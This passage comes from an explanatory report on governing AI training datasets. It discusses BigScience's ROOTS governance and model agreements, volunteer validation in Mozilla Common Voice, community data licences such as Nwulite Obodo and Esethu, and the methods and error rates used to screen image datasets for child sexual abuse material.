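| Data helper | Advises on the law and on the interests of people the data affects | A lawyer or an advocacy group |
| Data Stewardship Organization | Brings the other roles together and supplies model agreements and tools | A new international body |

Providers and hosts are both data custodians, because they hold data and set the terms on which others may use it. The plan calls for hosts in many countries, so a Kenyan who objects to the use of an article could complain to a Kenyan host, which would work under the same law and probably share her idea of what counts as private.

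A chain of contracts would connect the roles. Each party would have to pass on the conditions it had received and add its own, an arrangement that Jernite and colleagues call contractual flow-down. Modelers would also promise not to redistribute the text, and a host could require them to replace their copy with a fresh one at fixed intervals. Articles the host had deleted in the meantime would then disappear from the modelers' copies too. LAION has no such way to update copies of its datasets that people have already downloaded. However, replacing the copies would prevent researchers from repeating an experiment exactly once the text had changed.

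The coordinating body would have representatives from every role, but it would not be a party to any of the contracts. It could offer a standard licence, organise discussions and keep a list of how different licences combine. If a host ignored a complaint, only someone who had a contract with that host or a legal right against it could force it to act.

### What a newspaper could do under the model agreement

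The group also drafted a model agreement between provider and host. The provider lets the host store, process, label and share its text for research, and neither side pays the other. An annex offers options for sharing the text, ranging from a ban on passing it on to publication under an open licence. Between these, the provider can limit access to people who sign a promise not to redistribute the text, or to those who log in through a controlled system. The provider can also require users to release their results openly.

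The provider must have the right to share the text and must tell the host about any legal problem it discovers. The host must credit the provider and make "commercially reasonable efforts" to remove personal data. If the host learns of a claim against the text, it must stop using the text until the two sides resolve the matter. Neither is liable for what other users do.

Suppose a regional newspaper gives thirty years of articles to a national library on these terms. The newspaper allows access only to researchers who promise not to redistribute the articles. A university laboratory then trains a model on the archive. Three years later, the newspaper wants to leave the network and sell its archive to an AI company.

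A provider that wants to end the agreement must give its reasons and 60 days' notice, and must offer the library a chance to negotiate new terms. When the agreement ends, the library has 14 days to stop using the articles and must then delete them. It must also delete processed versions, which the agreement defines to include datasets that combine the articles with other text. Termination does not affect existing "derived work", which the agreement defines to cover any artifact made with the data, so a laboratory that has already trained a model on the articles can keep it.

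The laboratory's copy of the articles is a separate problem because the laboratory never signed anything with the newspaper. The newspaper has to rely on the library to enforce the library's contract with the laboratory. If the newspaper had instead allowed publication under a Creative Commons licence, people with copies could keep using them on those terms, since such licences cannot be revoked.

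The draft is also unclear in places that would matter in a dispute. One clause grants the library an "irrevocable, perpetual" licence, but another lets either side leave, so each side could cite a clause in its favour. The draft refers to a section on governing law that it does not contain. Disputes go first to a resolution process run by "the BigScience Community", an informal group that finished most of its organised work in May 2022.

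Someone named in an article has even less to rely on. The wider plan requires the host to remove private information when a person objects to it, but the model agreement does not promise this to outsiders. In most countries, outsiders could not enforce such a promise as a contract anyway, so they would have to use data protection law, where it applies.

### What BigScience managed to set up

Le Scao and colleagues say the project had too little time before training to fully establish the international organisation. Ideally, the project would have settled its governance, then chosen sources, then cleaned them. Because the supercomputer was available only at a fixed time, the groups had to do much of this work in parallel.

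BigScience still put parts of the plan into practice. It asked some providers for explicit permission, including the French newspaper *Le Monde* and the Allen Institute for AI, which manages a large collection of research papers. It kept the sources separate until late in the cleaning so that it could treat each one according to its own terms, and it released the corpus source by source.

People who committed to the ethical charter could directly download 223 (45%) of the 498 components. BigScience held back the other 275 because of their licences, the privacy risks or its agreements with the original custodians. Le Scao and colleagues do not break the number down by reason, so it is unclear how many custodians refused redistribution and how many components had a licence that nobody could establish. Each component also counts equally whatever its size, so the 45% figure does not show how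 much of the text is available.

BigScience held back more than half of the components, which is partly a success for the plan. It could respect a restriction on one source and still release another, whereas LAION published all its links on the same terms. But BigScience trained BLOOM on all 498 components and then published the model. The restrictions limit who can copy the text, but they came too late to keep the model from learning from it. They also make the corpus harder to audit, although researchers could apply for access to all of it and a public search tool allows some auditing.

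None of the project's accounts of what it built mentions the planned network of hosts. Hugging Face hosts the released components, and the 2022 papers name no other host. The papers also do not report anyone signing or enforcing the model agreement, so the exit procedure in the newspaper example is untested.

It is also unclear who maintains ROOTS now. The papers on the corpus and the governance plan name no maintainer for the years after the workshop, and no budget for one. BigScience's public repository of code for building the corpus had nine open issues in a 2026 listing, and nobody had changed the code for about three years. Someone may still answer complaints about the corpus itself, but a person with a complaint would have trouble finding out who is responsible for answering it.

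### Who took part and who did the work

More than 1,200 people registered for BigScience. Akiki and colleagues could trace a direct contribution to the released work for 365 of them, or about 30%. Those whose location was known lived in 38 countries, with the largest group in the United States. The count of 365 leaves out people who only gave advice or joined discussions, so it understates how many were active.

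The organisers also sent participants a survey, but only 24 replied. Most respondents were volunteers with a background in computer science. They liked the project's openness and rated communication within their own groups highly, but were less happy with communication between groups and with the dominance of English. People who joined late had trouble finding their way around the project. Several respondents wanted more steering and more funding. Almost 70% said they would join a follow-up project, though people who answer such a survey are probably keener than those who don't.

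About a third of the ROOTS paper's 54 authors had a Hugging Face affiliation, and according to its contributor list, they led most of the steps that shaped the final corpus, including gathering the nominated sources, extracting text from the websites, writing the filtering software, removing personal data and making the final quality checks. People from elsewhere ran hackathons, set cut-offs for their languages and added many of the datasets. An independent researcher did most of the work of removing duplicates from the web text. The list credits one person, Jörg Frohberg, with contacting licence holders.

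BigScience never became a legal entity, so it could not pay contributors or buy licences. It could ask newspapers only for free permission. Hugging Face supplied two programme managers, one full-time and one part-time. The project made decisions by consensus, and when that was too slow for a deadline, Hugging Face often stepped in with its own resources. Akiki and colleagues write that it is "far from certain" that the project would have succeeded without them.

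### Participation or consultation

A critic could say that this amounts only to consultation. Volunteers gave their knowledge and labour, while one company had the staff, the communication channels and the account that hosts the data. After the workshop ended, participants had no budget and no standing body to decide on new releases or removals. Most of the people who wrote the text, or whom it describes, never took part, and a Bengali speaker who sets a filter knows the language well but does not represent everyone who has written in it.

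The organisers defend the informal structure mainly on practical grounds. Akiki and colleagues argue that a legal entity would have taken too long to set up and would have put off some industry researchers, who could join an informal project without formal approval from their managers. However, the lack of an entity made joining harder for companies with strict legal departments. Akiki and colleagues also point out that a much smaller team could have trained a multilingual model on filtered OSCAR text. BigScience recruited widely because it wanted other people to shape the project, and it contacted many of them before it had settled its goals. Some participants used the workshop for their own research, for example on biomedical and historical texts.

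This is a good answer for the period when BigScience was building the corpus, because participants did more than advise. They added languages, chose the sources of most of the text and decided how strictly to filter the rest. But it does not answer the objection about what came afterwards. A speaker who had added a Basque source to ROOTS in 2021 had no agreed procedure for getting it removed in 2024, and no vote on who should run the corpus. The organisers recommend that future projects pay for programme managers from the start. Those managers would also need an employer that outlasts the computing grant, with the power to sign agreements and the money to honour them.

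## Language communities that collect and license their own data

Mozilla Common Voice volunteers record their own speech so that developers can build speech recognition for their languages, whereas BigScience's participants mostly chose text that other people had written for other purposes. The volunteers know what a recording is for before they make it, and other speakers check it before it goes into the standard training set. People whose words or pictures are scraped into a dataset usually have neither advantage.

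### How Common Voice checks a recording

Common Voice covered only English until 2018, when it opened to other languages. According to *Common Voice* (Ardila, Branson and colleagues, 2019), a community adds its language by having volunteers translate the website and gather at least 5,000 sentences for people to read. Two of three reviewers must approve each sentence a volunteer submits. If the language has more than 500,000 Wikipedia articles, software takes the initial sentences from those articles.

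A speaker then records a sentence, and other volunteers listen and vote on whether the recording matches the text. Two votes in favour make the clip valid, and two against make it invalid. Clips without enough votes at release go into a separate file called "other". Each release gives the vote counts for every clip and the speaker's age, gender and accent if the speaker chose to provide them.

If each listener approves a clip with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that the clip passes is

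*p*² + 2*p*²(1 − *p*) = *p*²(3 − 2*p*)

The first term covers two immediate approvals, and the second covers a split vote that the third listener settles by approving the clip. If listeners wrongly approve a bad clip one time in ten, 2.8% of bad clips pass. If they approve a good clip 95% of the time, 99.3% of good clips pass. A few careless votes therefore do little harm if listeners make mistakes independently, but they may not. If most of the volunteers who vote treat a regional accent as an error, a third vote probably won't get a clip in that accent approved.

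Ardila and colleagues acknowledge that bugs in the early voting system affected some released clips. For *Bengali Common Voice Speech Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022), researchers listened to 720 random clips, some of which volunteers had already accepted or rejected. Of these, 32 (4.4%) were muffled, nine contained stuttering and five had no speech. Including rarer problems such as loud background noise, about 8% of the clips were faulty, assuming none had more than one problem. Volunteers had finished checking only 14% of the Bengali recordings, so the sample is better evidence of the quality of uploaded clips than of those that pass the vote.

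### Where the voting falls behind

The Common Voice dataset for Pashto, a language with more than 60 million speakers, mainly in Afghanistan and Pakistan, has grown faster than volunteers have validated it. *From Scarcity to Scale* (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026) reports that the recordings grew from 1.5 hours in June 2023 to 115 hours in December 2024 and 2,769 hours in December 2025. Over the same period, the validated share fell from 85% to 56% and then to 35%. Nearly two thirds of the clips, about 1.57 million, were still waiting for volunteers' votes.

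Jahani and colleagues also give figures for four other languages in the December 2025 release. Dividing the hours by the number of speakers gives the averages below.

| Language | Hours recorded | Speakers | Average per speaker | Share of hours validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pashto | 2,769 | 6,654 | 25 minutes | 35% |
| Persian | 429 | 4,639 | 6 minutes | 87% |
| Urdu | 302 | 498 | 36 minutes | 27% |
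| Uzbek | 265 | 2,281 | 7 minutes | 38% |
| Arabic | 157 | 1,651 | 6 minutes | 58% |

The amount of audio alone doesn't explain the backlog, because Urdu has about a ninth as much as Pashto and an even lower validated share. In both languages, the average speaker has recorded far more than in the other three. That may be part of the cause, though five languages are too few to be sure. Volunteers check other people's recordings, so a language with a few prolific readers can run short of people to check them.

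The averages also hide how unevenly people shared the work. Jahani and colleagues measured this for Pashto with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone contributes equally and close to 1 when one person contributes everything:

*G* = 1 − 2 ∫₀¹ *L*(*x*) d*x*

Here *L*(*x*) is the share of validated clips that came from the least active fraction *x* of speakers. The result was 0.941, the same as if about 390 people had recorded equal amounts and the other 6,260 had recorded nothing. Speakers in their twenties and thirties supplied 79% of all Pashto clips, and those over sixty supplied less than 0.1%, so a speech recogniser trained on these clips may well work badly for older people.

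If none of the waiting Pashto clips has a vote yet, clearing the backlog would take at least 3.1 million votes and roughly 3,500 hours of listening. That is about half an hour for each of the 6,654 speakers. The community is large enough to do the work, but the project depends on who volunteers.

*SDS-200* (2022), a volunteer dataset of Swiss German speech, relies partly on recordings that nobody checked. Volunteers checked 33% of the recordings and accepted 88% of those. The curators also used unchecked recordings from anyone whose checked clips had passed more than 80% of the time. If a speaker had no checked clips, the curators kept recordings that lasted between 2 and 12 seconds, which removed many empty ones. The paper acknowledges that some bad clips probably got through.

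Speakers can plausibly vote on millions of short clips, but not on billions of items. Two votes on every pair in LAION-5B would total 11.7 billion. Mozilla counts 750,000 contributors to Common Voice over its whole history, and each would have to cast about 15,600 votes.

### Aya and Masakhane

The research lab of the AI company Cohere coordinated Aya, which applied a similar method to text. The Aya dataset, released in 2024, contains about 204,000 instructions with answers, which teach language models to respond to requests. About 3,000 volunteers in 119 countries produced them in 65 languages. Volunteers could write a new item, correct an existing one or rate someone else's work. In many languages, a few very active people did much of the work.

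Editing takes longer than voting, but it lets reviewers fix a poor item that Common Voice's listeners could only reject. It also requires more knowledge. Any Pashto speaker can tell whether a recording matches a sentence, but correcting an answer about medicine or history requires knowing whether the answer is true.

Masakhane, the African language research network that helped BigScience find sources, defines participation more broadly than supplying or checking data. Its 2020 paper *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* counts everyone a translation system depends on as a participant: the people who write the original text, translate it, curate it, build the models and evaluate the results. The paper lists nearly fifty authors, and the project was open to people with no formal training in the field. By this standard, a Common Voice volunteer who records sentences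 but has no part in the research is only partly a participant.

### The dispute over open licences

Common Voice releases its recordings under CC0, a Creative Commons tool that places a work in the public domain. Anyone may use them for any purpose without paying, giving credit or telling the speakers. As companies began to use open datasets in AI products, some communities that had contributed enthusiastically asked who was benefiting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* (2026). Others still preferred full openness.

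*noodl* (Tarkowski, 2026), a report commissioned by the Mozilla Foundation, sets out the case against giving every user of a dataset the same terms. A researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company have the same legal right to use an open dataset, but only the company has the computers, money and staff to turn it into a product quickly. The company can then take the local market before a local group has built anything. Melissa Omino, one of the lawyers behind an alternative licence, says the communities she consulted want to share, but openness as it now works "is actually harming them".

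Supporters of open licensing objected that terms like hers would close off a shared resource. They have a point, because extra conditions also deter small users who cannot afford legal advice, and datasets under incompatible terms are hard to combine. But dataset creators do not always choose open licences freely. Funders of African datasets often require CC0, and Chijioke Okorie, who designed the licence with Omino, found at her workshops that many language researchers used open licences without fully understanding them.

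Some groups withhold their data when they find no suitable licence. One project translated more than 5,000 sentences from Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, into English but did not release the dataset because it found no African-centred licence that would benefit the people who made the dataset. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) cites this case as one reason for writing its own licence.

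### What the new licences require

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wrote one of the earliest alternatives, the Kaitiakitanga licences, named from *kaitiaki*, a Māori word close to "guardian". Under the version for its pronunciation app, Rongo, recordings stay on the user's phone unless the user shares them. If they are shared, Te Hiku Media becomes guardian of the recordings and may use them to improve its own speech models and for Māori-led research on pronunciation, but only in ways that fit Māori values and help revive the language. A related licence covers the software that processes the recordings. According to Kukutai (2024), it forbids surveillance, tracking and building Māori language datasets.

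Under these terms, outsiders must ask permission to use the recordings. Reusing the wording of the licence also requires Te Hiku's permission. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) explains that the broadcaster's small team cannot answer every request about the licence and gives priority to Indigenous communities.

The Nwulite Obodo licence, by Okorie, Omino and colleagues, works more like an ordinary open licence. Users must give credit and license any adaptations under the same terms. Users in developing countries, which it defines as all those the World Bank does not class as high-income, pay nothing. Users elsewhere must first provide a benefit that the dataset's provider chooses, such as money, computing time or training.

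CIPIT, Omino's research centre in Kenya, helped to develop the licence, and its *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* explains some of the terms. Anyone sending the data to a richer country must check where the recipient is. A user who breaks the terms loses the right to use the data, but regains it by correcting the breach within 30 days. If a country becomes high-income, its users get five years to comply. CIPIT also describes limits on where users in developing countries may sell what they make, but Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text.

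Tarkowski also points out that companies in China owe nothing under these rules, even though China has some of the world's largest AI developers. The South African company Lelapa AI had argued for a boundary between Africa and everywhere else instead, and adopted it in the Esethu licence.

Rajab and colleagues, several of whom work at Lelapa, make Esethu data free for research and other non-commercial use under a Creative Commons licence. Companies need a separate commercial agreement and must pay a fee, but Lelapa and its partner waive the fee for African businesses. A business qualifies if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if its largest shareholding is African. All proceeds must fund new data in isiXhosa, the first language covered, or in other African languages.

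The two licences therefore treat the same user quite differently.

| User | Nwulite Obodo | Esethu |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan company | No payment | Commercial agreement, no fee |
| Indian or Chinese company | No payment | Commercial agreement and fee |
| US company | Benefit agreed before use | Commercial agreement and fee |
| US university doing research | Benefit agreed before use | No payment |

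### The Mozilla Data Collective

Mozilla's Data Collective, a platform for sharing and selling datasets, lets each provider choose its own terms. Providers can share openly, limit use to research or education, or approve each request themselves. They can also set a price and keep all of it, while the buyer pays the platform another 5%. The platform launched in November 2025 and became a separate British company the following year. Mozilla Foundation (2026) reports that more than 190 organisations had shared over 600 datasets by May 2026, and that the foundation had committed up to $10 million.

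According to SiliconANGLE, the company reviews every organisation and dataset before accepting it. It rejects copyrighted material if the uploader lacks the rights to it, even if the uploader claims fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Most general hosting sites are less strict. However, the platform's legal terms promised much less when it started. Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* (2025) say that Mozilla may conduct "limited vetting", does not guarantee that any dataset is legal, and need not get involved in disputes between providers and users.

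The same terms forbid users to identify the people in a dataset or to host copies elsewhere, unless the provider's licence allows it. A user whose account Mozilla closes must delete the data, unless the licence allows them to keep it. Since October 2025, people have had to open an account with the Data Collective to download Common Voice recordings, so Mozilla can see who downloads them. But the recordings are still under CC0, which lets anyone republish them despite the general ban on hosting copies, and people who downloaded earlier releases never accepted the new terms.

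### Little evidence of enforcement or income

By April 2026 the Nwulite Obodo licence covered one dataset, DhoNam, a collection of speech in Dholuo, a language spoken by about five million people in Kenya. Tarkowski found no settled answer to what a community could do if a company broke the terms. Breaches are also hard to detect because developers rarely disclose their training data. The licence's supporters hope that outreach will partly address these problems, and they think that requiring developers to contact a community before using its data is a benefit in itself.

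The Esethu licence started with a small test in which eight paid speakers recorded ten hours of isiXhosa. Further training on these recordings cut a speech model's word error rate from 35.6% to 31.0%, measured on 40 minutes of speech from two people. Rajab and colleagues projected that reinvested fees could expand the dataset to 893 hours within a year.

The projection is hard to reconcile with its own assumptions. It assumes that monthly income starts at 1% of the dataset's original cost and grows by 20% each quarter. At the original cost per hour, a year of that income would pay for less than two extra hours of speech. The dataset could reach 893 hours only if recording became far cheaper or income grew much faster. Rajab and colleagues report no actual income from the licence.

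The Data Collective began offering paid datasets on 30 July 2026, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Resource*. One of the first providers was Pangeanic, a commercial supplier of language data, so sales will not always bring money to a volunteer community. The Collective's founder, EM Lewis-Jong, describes access checks, contracts, takedown procedures and user reports of misuse in a September interview, *Who Gets to Own the Data That Builds AI?* (Cullen, 2026). Lewis-Jong gives no sales figures and accepts that these measures cannot keep out every bad actor.

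None of these accounts describes a company that stopped using a dataset, or paid a language community, because of one of these licences. But it is too early to call the licences failures, since most are only a year or two old and a private settlement might never become public. In a project called *The Sharing Shift*, Open Knowledge Foundation and the French research agency CNRS plan to develop enforceable terms and use court cases to support them.

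### Consent to training without control of the model

A data licence may not cover the finished model trained on that data, even if everyone obeys the licence. The London gallery Serpentine worked with 15 British choirs to record a dataset for *The Call*, an exhibition by artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst. The resulting Choral Data Trust had a data steward and rules drawn up with legal advisers. The choirs agreed to let outside partners train models on their singing.

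Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues (2026) report in *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* that the data contributors did not get to decide who could adapt the model, on what terms it could circulate, or what would happen to it after the exhibition. BigScience's model agreement had a similar gap, because it let a laboratory keep a model after the provider withdrew its text.

Perry and colleagues compare the choirs with the TRANSFER Data Trust, a cooperative that artists formed after their gallery closed in 2023. Its members keep their own archives, vote every quarter on who looks after the shared system, and can withdraw their work, but not from a model already trained on it. Contributors could still negotiate in advance for rights that don't require removing a particular voice from the model, such as a vote on new uses of the model or a date after which its owner must stop using it.

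### Who speaks for a language

All of these arrangements need someone to make decisions for the group. The people who worked on DhoNam chose its licence together at workshops, which gave them more say than most contributors to AI datasets get, but they were a tiny fraction of Dholuo speakers. Tarkowski notes that the licence cannot ensure that the wider community helps decide what benefit to ask for, because it includes no procedure for making that decision.

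Ostrom's principles, as Garrido-Merchán applies them to AI, require a community to have a defined membership and a way for most people affected by its rules to help change them, but language communities rarely have either. New Zealand law recognises the Māori language as a treasure belonging to the Māori people, but Te Hiku is one of many organisations that work with it. Users of Te Hiku's app can either accept the organisation as guardian of their recordings or keep the recordings to themselves.

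On the Data Collective, the organisation that uploads a dataset holds the rights and sets the terms. This works fairly well when organisations disagree, since one can publish openly while another charges. It is less helpful to a speaker who disagrees with the organisation that recorded her. The Nwulite Obodo project suggests that contributors sign a "split sheet" at the start, recording what each person did and what percentage each is due. This can prevent arguments over money, but it leaves out speakers who did not contribute but may still care how companies use their language.

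Letting each group choose its own terms also favours the group with the most permissive terms. Suppose half of a language's activists release 500 hours of speech under CC0 and the other half charge companies for a similar 500 hours. A company can train on the free recordings and ignore the rest, so the first group's choice lowers the price the second can ask. The second group could prevent this only by persuading the first to withhold its recordings, but the speakers in the first group have an equal claim to decide how their own voices are used.

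## Screening images for illegal material

Curators usually may not open an image they suspect is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because opening it means downloading it, and possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries. They therefore can't review such images the way Common Voice volunteers review doubtful clips, by playing them and voting. To remove CSAM without seeing it, curators rely on software and on the few organisations legally allowed to view it.

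### Who may look

*Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) describes what different groups may do with CSAM, mainly under US law. Members of the public may not access CSAM, and they cannot get the lists of hashes (digital fingerprints) that identify it. AI developers can get the hashes but, with narrow exceptions, may not access the images or train a detector on them. Reporting hotlines may receive and store the images and train detectors. Police may do all of this, and only they may generate CSAM to test what an AI model can do.

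Hotlines such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) examine images and share hashes of those they confirm as illegal, so that others can recognise the files without viewing them.

David Thiel, who found child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B while at the Stanford Internet Observatory, said in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that researchers may not go looking for CSAM and must report any they come across. People had suspected for some time that the dataset contained such images, but they had only anecdotal evidence.

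His team avoided the problem by dividing the work. The researchers sent image addresses to a Microsoft service, which fetched each picture and compared it with known abuse images. They passed the addresses of any matches to C3P, whose staff could lawfully open the pictures and remove false matches. The researchers viewed no abuse content, according to Stanford University's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. Having fewer people view the pictures also reduces harm, since Kale and colleagues list trauma and post-traumatic stress among the risks of exposure.

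### Matching known images

Exact hashes, such as MD5 or SHA-256, match only if two files are identical. A curator can check the hash of every picture in a dataset against a hotline's list of hashes of illegal images and delete any matches. Each lookup takes a tiny fraction of a second, so this works even for billions of items.

If a link dataset includes image hashes, a curator can compare them with lists of known illegal images without downloading anything, even when the links have died. Thiel's team compared exact hashes in LAION-5B's metadata with a list from NCMEC and found a number of matches. Thiel called this "not the most desirable way to do it" because it misses the many copies that websites have resized or recompressed.

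A perceptual hash records how a picture looks. Typical software shrinks the picture, discards the colour and turns the broad pattern of light and dark into a fixed number of bits. A large and a small copy of the same photograph then have nearly the same hash. PDQ, a method published by Meta, compares two hashes *a* and *b* by counting the bits that differ:

*d*(*a*, *b*) = Σ |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|

The software reports a match if *d* is below a chosen limit. A higher limit catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which Thiel's team used, works on the same principle but measures distance differently. Thiel considers false matches unlikely but expects a few, which is one reason to have a hotline confirm the results.

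Neither kind of hash can identify a picture that no hotline has catalogued. That includes newly made photographs and most AI-generated images.

Speed depends on where the matching happens. Thiel recalled that the Microsoft service accepts five queries a second by default. At that rate, checking all of LAION-5B would take

5.85 billion ÷ 5 per second = 1.17 billion seconds ≈ 37 years

and CommonPool's 12.8 billion pictures would take 81 years. Half a million pictures would take only 28 hours, so Thiel's team began with the pictures most likely to show abuse.

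The 37 years reflect the limit on one online service, not the speed of hashing. LAION's scripts handled thousands of links a second. They held each picture in memory briefly and could have computed a perceptual hash before discarding it. Thiel says that LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image at that stage if it had consulted a child safety organisation. "Every" may be optimistic, since no list is complete and heavily altered copies can escape a match, but he is right that the crawl was the best time to screen. A curator who waits until after publication has to download billions of pictures again and cannot check those that have gone offline.

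### Finding images that no hotline has catalogued

Curators can avoid some illegal material before they download anything. Kale and colleagues describe lists of allowed and disallowed websites, which developers use to keep their crawlers away from sites that host CSAM. The lists take almost no effort to apply, but they don't help with an abuse image on an otherwise ordinary site.

LAION relied on a keyword filter. According to Thiel, its software used a model to judge what each picture showed and compared the result with a list of unwanted terms. He thinks this removed some illegal images, but that several of the terms were poorly chosen. Some were legal categories, which don't correspond to anything a model has learned to recognize. Keyword filters that search captions have another weakness, because they can only detect what someone chose to write about the picture.

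Similarity search starts from confirmed abuse images. For LAION, software could reuse the numbers CLIP had computed for each picture to rank the dataset by cosine similarity to a confirmed image. Thiel likens this to a reverse image search for the same theme instead of the same picture. His team found hundreds of thousands of new candidates this way, then checked them with PhotoDNA.

The results are only candidates, because a lawful picture can share a setting or subject with an illegal one. If a starting image were a harmless photograph matched by mistake, the search would return more harmless photographs like it, so the team wanted C3P's verdicts before going further. This kind of search is also unlikely to find abuse that doesn't resemble anything already confirmed.

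A classifier estimates how likely a picture is to be CSAM, and it can flag previously unknown pictures. Training it requires real abuse images and normally a hotline's help. Companies that run these classifiers also have to avoid storing the pictures they receive. Hive's *CSAM Detection* describes how the company's service, a collaboration with the child safety nonprofit Thorn, turns each picture into a list of scores, permanently deletes the picture and then classifies the scores.

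Thiel's report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined exact hashes, perceptual hashes, similarity search and classifiers. Combining them made sense because the methods fail on different pictures. A classifier may catch a new photograph that has no hash on record, and an exact hash can identify a known picture that has since disappeared from the web.

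### Why rare images produce so many false alarms

Suppose LAION-5B contains 1,000 illegal images, roughly the number that Stanford's team verified, and a classifier wrongly flags one harmless picture in a thousand. It will then raise about 5.85 million false alarms. If it also catches 90% of the illegal images, the share of its flags that are correct (its precision) is

precision = 900 / (900 + 5,850,000) ≈ 0.015%

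or about one flag in 6,500. Someone who spent ten seconds on each flag, eight hours a day for 220 days a year, would need more than nine years to review them all. That person would also need legal authority to look. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless picture in 6.5 million.

The same classifier's flags would be right far more often on a website where one upload in a thousand is abusive. Out of a million uploads, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 999, so nearly half of its flags would be right. Success rates from online platforms are therefore a poor guide to how a classifier will perform on a web crawl.

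Curators can delete every flagged picture without reviewing it, which platforms often cannot do. Losing 5.85 million pictures would shrink LAION-5B by only 0.1%, and no user would lose an account or face a police report because of a mistake. Curators of a dataset this large can therefore accept a fairly high rate of false alarms if it helps the classifier miss less illegal material.

This also has drawbacks. Family and medical photographs would probably be overrepresented among the wrongly deleted pictures, since a classifier is more likely to mistake them for abuse than it is a picture of a car. Deleting an entry from a link dataset also leaves the picture on the web, where it continues to harm the child, so someone has to report it to a hotline. But sending a hotline millions of addresses of mostly harmless pictures would make the real cases hard to find. Thiel's team sent C3P only the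 pictures that scored highest on Thorn's classifier, which kept the number manageable but left lower-scoring ones unchecked.

### OpenAI's classifier and its error rates

Until recently, curators had little evidence for choosing an error rate because the makers of CSAM classifiers did not publish their classifiers' error rates. That changed on 16 November 2026, when OpenAI (2026) released a classifier with a model card, a document that describes how a model was made and how well it performs. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls this the first model card for a CSAM classifier. ROOST develops free online safety tools and connected one of them to OpenAI's classifier, so it is not an independent source.

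OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on restricted data from past NCMEC cases. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points to a large racial gap in the results. The main signal detected 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Its miss rate for the first group, 38.7%, was therefore about two and a half to four times the rates for the others.

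A curator who relied on this classifier alone could leave a disproportionate number of images of abused Black children in the dataset. Rodriguez and colleagues think other companies' classifiers probably have similar biases, but nobody can check without comparable figures. ROOST adds that the model card acknowledges weaker results for the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video.

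OpenAI also compared the classifier with its existing tool on user-uploaded images. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Precision, the share of flagged images that are abusive, would therefore nearly double.

Three early users also reported results. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. These figures measure different things, so they can't be ranked. The 72% comes from fal's own traffic, where abuse may be far more common than in a web crawl. ROOST points out the model card's warning that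 precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision in use.

### What a small project can obtain

OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, lists most of the tools below. A curator needs both matching software and hash lists, which often come from different organisations.

| Tool | What it provides | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA (Microsoft) | Perceptual hashing | Eligible companies can get a sublicence through the Tech Coalition's free Pathways programme |
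| PDQ (Meta) | Perceptual hashing | Open source, but needs a separate hash list |
| NCMEC hash lists | Hashes of known CSAM, including AI-generated images | By contacting NCMEC |
| Image Intercept (IWF) | A hash-matching service that needs little technical skill | Eligible small businesses and startups |
| Safer (Thorn) | Hash matching and classifiers | From Thorn |
| Content Safety API (Google) | A classifier that ranks pictures for review | By application |
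| CSAM Image Classifier (OpenAI) | A classifier with a separate signal for AI-generated images | Free for approved organisations |
| Coop (ROOST) | Review queues, decision records and reporting to NCMEC | Free, on the user's own servers |

To get OpenAI's classifier, an organisation must show that it can review flagged pictures and report them to NCMEC. ROOST says that Coop is the only free tool that does both, so a group can now detect, review and report illegal images without paying for software, though it still needs trained reviewers.

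OpenAI also tells developers never to submit known CSAM and not to send suspected CSAM to its general moderation model. A small project therefore can't measure the classifier's miss rate on confirmed abuse images before relying on it. ROOST has begun independent research, led by *Position* co-author Rebecca Portnoff, into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools. This research may eventually give curators better figures.

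Most of these offers are designed for online services. OpenAI's guide covers user accounts, uploads and bans, but doesn't mention people who scrape pictures to build a dataset. Thorn is an exception, advertising its classifier specifically for image and video training datasets (Thorn, 2025). Volunteers who collected the pictures themselves may be in a different legal position from a platform reviewing its users' uploads, and would need legal advice in their own country before anyone opened a flagged file.

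Hash matching suits a volunteer project better because the curators can delete matches without looking at them. LAION later obtained hash lists from the IWF and C3P to repair LAION-5B, so a small nonprofit can get access to them. But a hotline needs to know who will hold its list and be responsible for how it is used. BigScience never became a legal entity, so one of its member institutions would have had to sign the agreement.

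### What companies disclose about their own screening

A large company can more easily afford lawyers, trained reviewers and a standing relationship with NCMEC. OpenAI (2025) states that it avoids CSAM and filters it out of its training data. The company also uses Thorn's classifier and IWF blocklists to detect abuse in its products. Its statement omits the number of training images it checked or removed, so outsiders cannot compare its screening with LAION's.

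Kale and colleagues observe that AI developers typically publish only general descriptions of their safety measures. The number of reports a company sends to a hotline doesn't show how carefully it screens either, because a high count can result from a careful search or from a large amount of illegal material. ROOST cautions that hotline figures reflect detection and reporting, not the true volume of abuse.

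Thiel suspects that other image generators have the same problem as those trained on LAION-5B, to varying degrees, but he could not check their private training data.

### What removal does to the trained model

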